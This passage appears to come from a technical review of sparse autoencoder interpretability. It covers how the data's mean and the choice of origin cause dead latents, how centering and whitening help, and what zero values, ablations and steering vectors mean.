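The first term is constant and the second varies with the activation. In $d$ dimensions, the constant term has a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across latents. The varying term has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. If it is roughly Gaussian, its largest value over 100,000 activations is about 4.26 standard deviations. A latent whose constant term is more negative than this never gets a positive input. The dimension cancels, and the share of such latents is

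$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to be among the $k$ largest at least once. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ latents are selected every time. For $k=64$ and 8,192 latents, the share never selected is about $\Phi(2.42-4.26/\gamma)$, including latents whose input is never positive.

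| $\gamma$ | Input never positive | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | Approximation not accurate |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The middle column can't exceed 50%, because half of the random rows point toward the mean rather than away from it.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data and on 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents at initialization was 0.82 for latents with no positive input and 0.89 for latents that never win. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be. But the formula has no fitted parameters, and on synthetic data the results were the same whether they changed $\mu$ or $\sigma$.

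$\gamma$ was measured after applying LayerNorm to each activation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by the standard deviation of its coordinates. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, which has the wrong sign. The justification is that rescaling an activation doesn't change which latents win when the biases are zero, but differences in length between activations inflate $\sigma$.

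The formula also overestimates how many latents die in some layers, because real activations have rare extreme values. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the varying term typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.26, so some latents that the formula counts as dead still activated.

### Training doesn't move the bias far enough

A decoder bias equal to $\mu$ would remove the constant term and revive these latents. Simon and colleagues tracked the bias on synthetic data to see whether it reached $\mu$.

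| $\gamma$ | Progress of the bias toward $\mu$ |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | About 99% within 200,000 steps |
| About 20 | About 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

The best bias isn't exactly $\mu$, but in this synthetic data it would differ by only about 1% of $\mu$'s length at $\gamma=20$ if the SAE found the true features. That difference is too small to explain the missing 10%. At $\gamma\ge30$, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

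They then froze the bias in training runs at $\gamma=20$. Latents that had positive inputs but were not selected by TopK still revived within about 200,000 steps, because the selected latents became less active. Latents that started with only negative inputs never revived. They receive no gradient, so their encoder rows cannot change, and only a change in the bias could bring their inputs above zero.

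Simon and colleagues give two reasons why the bias is slow to reach the mean. First, the gradient of an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with $\lVert\mu\rVert$, while the gradient of the bias doesn't. Second, the active latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error to move the bias toward it. The bias covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps when the weights were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

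The optimizer also limits how far the bias can move. Adam, which Gao and colleagues use, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. At 0.001, the highest rate that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations, 100,000 steps can move a bias coordinate by about 100. AlphaFold3's mean activation has a length of about 80,000, and after 100,000 steps the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to it.

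$\gamma$ predicts how many latents start out dead, but how many recover also depends on the size of the mean. One layer of ESM3 has about the same $\gamma$ as AlphaFold3, and both started with 98% dead latents, but the ESM3 layer's mean is about 160 times smaller. After the same amount of training, 83% of the ESM3 layer's latents were dead, while AlphaFold3 still had 98%.

Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate of the decoder bias should in theory scale with the magnitude of the data, but that this made little difference in practice. Their inputs had unit norm and the bias started at the geometric median, so it needed to change little during training.

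Common remedies for dead latents don't replace a better starting point. AuxK, an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. It didn't make the bias learn faster, but at moderate $\gamma$ it helped by keeping other latents from dropping below zero as the winning latents became less active.

This is consistent with the shift argument. The SAE with a large bias and no dead latents exists whether or not the data is centered, but training that starts from a zero bias may never reach it. Melchior and colleagues likewise found that centering helps when training autoencoders, even though it only reparameterizes the same model.

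Initializing the learned origin at $\mu$ works even though $\mu$ isn't the origin $b$, because the two are close. If $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is about 10 and $\gamma=8$, the mean is about 80 from zero, but in the example with 10,000 features it is only 1 from $b$.

### What a centered start improved

Simon and colleagues call their remedy mean-centering but implement it as a centered start, which is equivalent because their SAE is tied. At initialization, the centered start reduced dead latents from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75% of the latents were dead after training without it. AuxK reduced this to about 25%, and the centered start kept it near zero.

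For the synthetic data, the learned dictionary was scored by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest dictionary column, averaged over the true directions. At $\gamma=40$, the score was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. A random dictionary with 100 columns, the default size in these experiments, would score roughly 0.35, so the SAE trained without centering had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

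On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well.

| Latents in the SAE | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size.

Centering made very little difference for the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. Their $\gamma$ is low, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. These models are all small by current standards, and the largest is Pythia-410M. For a larger language model, measuring $\gamma$ would be safer than assuming it is low.

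The results also depend on how the comparison SAE's bias was initialized. It started at zero, as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. SAEs that start the decoder bias at the geometric median or set the encoder biases from data compensate for the mean from the start.

Per-vector normalization wasn't a good substitute for centering. On ESM3, LayerNorm with rescaling reduced dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than an SAE trained without preprocessing.

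### When the mean is a bad center

In four of the 19 models, a few activations have such large norms that they pull the mean away from most of the data. The table shows the share of latents that TopK never selects at initialization, for the layer of each model where the choice of center matters most.

| Model | Bias starts at zero | At the mean | At the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
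| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

For three of these models, starting the bias at the mean is worse than not centering at all. A typical activation is far from the mean, always in about the same direction, so the constant term returns. The geometric median avoids this because an activation's influence on it doesn't grow with distance. In the other 15 models, the mean and geometric median nearly coincide. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric median as the default.

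### Whitening

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that centering did not eliminate dead latents on the representative layer of the genomic model Evo1. After centering, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization, and about 58% were dead after training. This result appears in the full text, but the lay summary says that subtracting the average eliminates feature death in every model tested.

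Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies in four directions. Latents that happen to align with those directions have the most variable inputs, and TopK selects them nearly every time. Centering doesn't change this, since it affects only the mean.

Whitening does. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data to its principal directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

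$$y=\Lambda^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x-\mu),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the principal directions and $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them. The whitened data vary equally in every direction. On Evo1, this reduced dead latents at initialization from 73% to zero. Dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation only reduced them to 49%, because the coordinates stayed correlated.

Unlike a shift, whitening can change which solution is best. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) trains the SAE on whitened activations but measures reconstruction error after undoing the transformation. The L1 penalty applies to the codes of the whitened data. If the decoder columns have length 1 in the whitened space, moving a reconstruction by one unit in the original space along a principal direction with variance $v$ adds $1/\sqrt v$ to the penalty instead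 of 1, so the penalty is smaller along directions with higher variance. Measuring the error in the whitened space instead would also give more weight to small errors in low-variance directions.

Sarawatula and Klindt tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using two dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels. These are the averages.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
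|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy when one latent has to identify a property | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective effect of removing a concept's latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single latents more informative in both ReLU and TopK SAEs but made reconstructions slightly worse. The improvements on the other two measures were significant only for ReLU. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% increase on the last measure, but from a very low starting value, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the ordinary TopK SAEs on both of these measures.

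They explain the benefit with a simulation of two sparse sources mixed in two dimensions. The directions that give the sparsest codes match the true ones only after whitening, because whitening makes the true directions perpendicular in this case. If $x-\mu=As$ with uncorrelated sources of variance 1, the covariance of $x$ is $AA^{\top}$. Whitening by a matrix $W$ makes $WAA^{\top}W^{\top}$ the identity, so a square $WA$ has perpendicular columns. Perpendicular directions also made independent rare sources easier to recover in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem. With more features than dimensions, as is assumed for SAEs, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and the simulation doesn't show how much of the benefit remains.

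The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of centering from that of rescaling, since whitening does both. Centering changed little on other Pythia models, so rescaling probably caused most of the difference in this experiment.

### A better start without changing the data

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that uneven variance contributes to dead latents. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the most dead latents appeared in the layers whose mean-centered activations had the lowest effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations vary in.

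They remedy this by starting the encoder rows and decoder columns inside the directions where the data vary most. Like a centered start, this does not change the data or the loss, so the best solution stays the same. Together with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer, it reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

The method was less useful on Evo1, where Simon and colleagues found that it prevented dead latents only when they restricted all the starting directions to a line or a plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary. They suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension, but this threshold isn't sharp. After centering, 20.8% of latents were dead in an ESM3 layer whose effective rank was 1.44% of the dimension, but only 2.3% were dead in a DINOv2-L layer where it was 1.30%.

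The threshold also can't be applied to Wang and colleagues' figures, in which the effective rank of attention outputs is about 60% of the full dimension. They compute effective rank from the standard deviations along the principal directions, while Simon and colleagues use the variances. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 using standard deviations and 1.06 using variances. Squaring gives the larger direction more weight, which lowers the effective rank of the same activations.

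## Does a latent at zero mean that a concept is absent?

When a latent is at zero, the SAE reconstructs the activation without that latent's column. The concept can still be present, because the offset may already contain it or the latent may have failed to activate.

### Readings that depend on the origin

A decoder column is the reconstruction with its latent at 1 minus the reconstruction with it at 0. Adding the same vector to every activation changes neither the columns nor the codes, as long as the biases adjust.

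Moving the origin relative to the data changes the codes. If a latent is 1 on one token and 2 on another, a shift can turn these values into 2 and 3. The difference is still 1, but the second value is no longer twice the first. After a flip, the latent is strongest on the tokens where it was off.

Cosines between activation vectors are even more sensitive to the origin. Take the points $(5,1)$ and $(3,3)$ from the earlier examples.

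| Origin | Cosine between the two points |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.83 |
| (3, 1) | 0 |
| (3.75, 1.75), the mean of the four points | −0.88 |

The same two points can look similar, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending on the origin used to compare them. Cosines between decoder columns don't depend on where the data lie, although flipping one of the two columns reverses the sign.

### A property of 80% of tokens

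Suppose that 80% of the tokens in a dataset come from English text, and that activations represent English by adding a vector $v$ of length 1. A sparsity penalty favors the more frequent state as the origin, so the offset contains $v$. The latent has the column $-v$ and is 1 on the 20% of tokens that aren't English.

Someone testing whether the model uses this property might find the latent that best predicts it and set that latent to zero, expecting to remove the property. The edit changes nothing on English tokens, because the latent is already at zero there. On the other tokens, the edit inserts the property by adding $v$, which makes those tokens look English.

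The table shows how much of $v$ the reconstruction contains after each edit.

| Edit | English tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Latent for presence set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent for absence set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either latent set to its mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If a latent has mean $\bar z_j$ and maximum $M$, the flipped latent has mean $M-\bar z_j$, so setting the latent to its mean gives the same reconstruction whichever end of the property is the origin. A shift also leaves the result unchanged, but a trade changes it. In a group with exactly one active latent, setting one member to its mean breaks the constant total that the trade relies on. The result then depends on how much of the group's common part is in the offset and how much is in the columns.

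Setting a latent to its mean also has drawbacks. It changes every token, and no real token contains 0.8 of $v$. The mean also depends on which data we average over. If every prompt in an experiment is English, the latent for absence has a mean of zero, so setting it to its mean does nothing.

When we edit one rare latent at a time, it makes little difference whether we set it to zero or to its mean. A latent that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.01. But the differences add up if we edit many latents together. Setting all latents to zero gives the offset, while setting them all to their means gives the average reconstruction. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the distance between these two points is a tenth of the distance from the offset to a typical activation.

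### Zero and mean ablation in practice

Ablation means replacing part of a network's computation with an uninformative value. Researchers use it to measure how much a model relies on a component, such as an attention head.

*Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives the usual argument for replacing a component's value with its mean. If later layers have no access to the value, the mean is the best general guess, whereas a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal. The paper also mentions the objection that means can produce unusual states too, and that random samples of real values may be better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats the experiments with means. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the reduced model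 needed more components to perform well with zero ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement value matters. An ablation can do damage by deleting information about the input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or enter a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. Zero, the mean, and this constant all contain no information about the input, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

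They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing.

They also compared each method's ranking of the components with a ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a similar sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for replacement with zero, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the best constant.

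These results are for attention heads and MLP blocks, the feed-forward layers of a transformer. They don't transfer directly to SAE latents. A sparse latent is at zero most of the time, so later layers often receive activations without its column, and zero is a much less unusual value for it than for an attention head. But zeroing the latent for absence in the English example is still spoofing, because it makes a French token's activation look like English.

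Li and Janson's method would avoid the orientation problem, because replacing a latent by a constant $a$ has the same effect as replacing the flipped latent by $M-a$. The best edit is therefore the same in both descriptions. If the later computation were linear and we measured damage by squared error, the best constant would be the latent's mean. In a real network, the best constant depends on the model and the task, so it doesn't give the latent a general "off" value.

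### Silent latents are harder to check than active ones

Even with the right orientation, a latent at zero is good evidence of absence only if it reliably switches on when the concept is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this property sensitivity and distinguish it from specificity, which means that the concept is present when the latent is active. They trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and, to assess specificity, had another Claude model rate how well text matched the proposed meanings of four latents. Text that activated a latent strongly matched very well, and text that activated it weakly matched less well. They found it harder to measure sensitivity rigorously across many latents.

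High specificity doesn't imply high sensitivity. Suppose a latent fires only on tokens that have its concept, but misses half of them. If 1% of tokens have the concept, it is present on just 0.5% of the tokens where the latent is zero. If 80% have it, that share rises to 67%. So when the latent is zero on a randomly chosen token, the concept is very likely absent if it is rare, but not if it is this common.

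A latent can be zero even when its concept is present. Its encoder bias can keep it off when the concept is only weakly present, and the L1 penalty or TopK can leave the concept out of the code. In a larger dictionary, narrower latents may also activate in its place for some instances of the concept.

### Raw zero

Some parts of a network give raw zero a definite meaning. An MLP block computes a number $a_i$ for each of its neurons and outputs

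$$\sum_i a_iv_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector for neuron $i$. (This leaves out any bias.) The block adds this output to the residual stream, the running sum that all layers read from and write to. A neuron at zero adds nothing. In many current models, another factor multiplies the neuron's value before the output, and zero is the only value that makes this product zero whatever the other factor is.

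Normalization layers also use raw zero. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Gemma models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so $x$ and $2x$ give the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All points on a ray from raw zero therefore give the next layer the same input, which would not be true of a ray starting anywhere else. LayerNorm works similarly.

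Neither fact shows that zero is a neutral state. If a neuron is usually near 2, the rest of the network has trained with a constant contribution of about $2v_i$, and setting the neuron to zero removes that contribution, which may have a large effect. Normalization measures a vector's length from raw zero, but a zero vector has no direction to normalize, so this isn't evidence that the zero vector represents a text with no concepts in it.

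Raw zero has no special role for the vectors a language model uses to score possible next tokens. If the score of token $y$ is $h^{\top}u_y$, adding a vector $c$ to every $u_y$ changes all scores by the same amount, $h^{\top}c$. The usual softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the predictions stay the same. Whether raw zero is a natural origin therefore depends on which vectors we are factorizing.

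### A factorization without an offset

Raw zero is best justified as the origin for MLP activations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2026) factorizes these activations using semi-NMF without an offset. An all-zero code therefore reconstructs an activation in which every neuron is at zero, so the MLP adds nothing to the residual stream.

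The columns have to represent any constant background. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the fit keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each column, so that each feature is a small group of neurons. A background spread over all neurons would then need at least 100 columns, and the main experiments use only 100. It would end up mostly in the reconstruction error, or split among the features.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva fitted the model to activations from 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts. They had a language model describe each feature from the inputs that used it most, then write new sentences, some matching the description and some neutral. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine between the feature and any token's activation. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for matching sentences to the average for neutral ones. More than 75% of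 the features had positive scores, and the scores were generally comparable to those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

These cosines are measured from raw zero, so a constant background can change the score. Suppose the averages are 0.3 for matching sentences and 0.1 for neutral ones, which gives a score of $\log3\approx1.1$. A background that raises both averages by 0.2 lowers the score to $\log(5/3)\approx0.5$, although they still differ by 0.2. The paper suggests that the negative scores of some features may reflect noise or biases specific to a layer.

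In the steering test, the researchers added each feature to the model's computation while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They tried both $f$ and $-f$ at seven strengths and kept the best result. They included $-f$ because some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. Semi-NMF features scored higher than SAE latents at every tested layer, and often matched or exceeded directions found with labeled examples.

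This is good evidence that the features affect the model's output. But the test can't distinguish a latent for presence from a latent for absence, because reversing the feature gives the same set of trials. It also doesn't show that raw zero is a better origin than a learned offset, because the SAEs differed in other ways and the small SAEs trained on the same data had problems with dead latents. A more direct test would fit the same activations by semi-NMF with and without an offset, which the paper doesn't do.

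The study is also small, with at most 400 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic comparisons of semi-NMF and SAEs at large scale are still limited.

### The dataset mean

The strongest evidence for using the mean comes from steering. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) average a model's activations on texts with some property, such as fantasy stories, and subtract its average activations on a sample of training text. They then add the resulting vector to the model's activations to make it produce more text with that property.

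Before the mean was subtracted, the GPT-2 XL vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all pointed most strongly to the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After subtraction, the top words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", and those for sports included "victorious".

They also tested vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, an older open model, subtracting the mean raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. It didn't help at every layer, and how far a layer's activations lie from zero didn't seem to predict whether it would help.

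Jorgensen and colleagues' explanation is that each activation contains a constant vector $b$ in addition to the property, and that the training mean is approximately $b$. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) likewise says this constant carries no information about the task.

But the method can work even if the mean isn't close to $b$. Let $f$ be the property's direction, and let $\alpha_{\text{target}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ be its average strengths in the two datasets. If everything else averages out to the same vector in both, then

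$$\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{train}}=(\alpha_{\text{target}}-\alpha_{\text{train}})f.$$

If a property with direction $f$ is present in all the target text and 80% of the training text, the difference between their means is $0.2f$. This points in the correct direction even though the training mean contains $0.8f$. Successful steering therefore shows that the training mean is a useful point of comparison, but not that the property is absent from it.

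*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses a slightly different comparison to steer a model toward a language. It subtracts the mean of the other languages instead of the mean of all of them, then scales the result to length 1. If language $L$ makes up a fraction $q$ of the data, the two differences are related by

$$\mu_L-\mu_{\text{all}}=(1-q)(\mu_L-\mu_{\text{others}}).$$

These two reference points give steering vectors with the same direction, so the vectors are identical after scaling. But the choice of reference point would change what zero means in a code.

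### The learned offset

The learned offset works best when each feature is usually off. The sparsest description then starts from the point where every feature is off, so a latent at zero means that its feature is absent in the ordinary sense. Unlike the mean, this origin doesn't contain a small amount of every feature.

For common features, the penalty can reverse a latent's meaning, as in the English example. We can't detect this from how often the latent fires, because the latent for absence fires on 20% of tokens and a latent for the presence of another property might do the same. We learn more by comparing the tokens where the latent is off with those where it is on and seeing what each group has in common.

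It would also help to know whether different SAEs for the same activations learn the same offset, but none of the studies discussed so far compares decoder biases across random seeds or dictionary sizes. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three had a learned decoder bias and used the same normalization, so their biases could be compared directly.

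Comparing the biases of two SAEs would also require comparing their dictionaries. If the biases differ by a multiple of one dictionary column, and that column is reversed in the other SAE, the two SAEs may represent the data equivalently and differ only by a flip. Before comparing, we should also add to each bias the constant contribution of any always-active latent.

### An origin for each context

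No single origin may suit all activations. The per-token offsets of Dooms and Wilhelm are one alternative. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the activation space into regions, each with its own origin. In region $k$, their model is

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz_k+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's center and the columns of $W_k$ are directions in which activations vary around it. They fitted up to about 32,000 regions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions per region. Some regions collected uses of a single word, while others covered a broad theme such as movies or emotions.

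The coefficients $z_k$ can have either sign and average zero in the model, so $z_k=0$ means "typical for this region". The tokens at both ends of a direction were interpretable. Rotating a region's directions and coefficients together gives an equally good model, so a zero in one coordinate has no fixed meaning.

This is a sensible way to describe what is unusual about an activation in its context, but the origin now depends on how many regions we choose. With one region, the best-fitting center is the dataset mean. If every activation had its own region, the coefficients would have nothing left to describe. If English and French text have separate regions, the language is part of the center, and none of the ten coefficients has to encode it.

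The method steered the models better than SAE latents in most settings, typically with about twice the score. To steer toward a region, it replaces $x$ by

$$(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k=x+\alpha(\mu_k-x).$$

This moves $x$ part of the way toward another point. Adding a constant to all activations and centers adds the same constant to the result, so the edit doesn't depend on where raw zero is. The steering results support the claim that the regions describe concepts, but they don't show that a region's concepts are absent at its center.

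### Concepts as vectors and shapes

The geometry of concepts might offer independent evidence about the origin. Earlier work represented a contrast, such as male and female, by a direction, the difference between two points. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend this to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", which they represent as vectors. They represent a category with several members as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

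*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes these vectors as having a fixed magnitude, and the polytope as typically a simplex. Magnitude is measured from an origin, but moving all of a simplex's corners together preserves its shape, so we can't locate the origin by finding a simplex.

Right angles between a concept and its subdivisions look more promising, because they can depend on the origin. Suppose "animal" is at $(2,0)$, "mammal" at $(2,1)$ and "bird" at $(2,-1)$. From zero, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and "bird". From the origin $(0,-1)$, the vector for "animal" is $(2,1)$. Its dot products with the two steps are 1 and −1, so the right angles are gone, although the average dot product is still zero.

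That average is zero for any origin if the vector for the general concept is the mean of its members' vectors, because the steps to the members then sum to zero. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence for either a particular origin or a real hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes this research more broadly, arguing that the orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't.

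*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchy is real but derives its geometry from how often words appear near each other, without exactly orthogonal concept directions. In both word embeddings and language models, the main directions of variation first separate broad groups of concepts and then narrower ones. This separation depends only on the differences between points, so it doesn't require a natural origin either.

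The weekday features found by Shafran, Geiger and Geva include neurons common to all seven days and neurons specific to each day. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the common neurons raised the scores of all seven day names. Amplifying those specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered the scores of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. If every text in a dataset mentioned a weekday, a sparse code could put the common neurons in the offset, and no latent would represent the fact that the texts are about weekdays.
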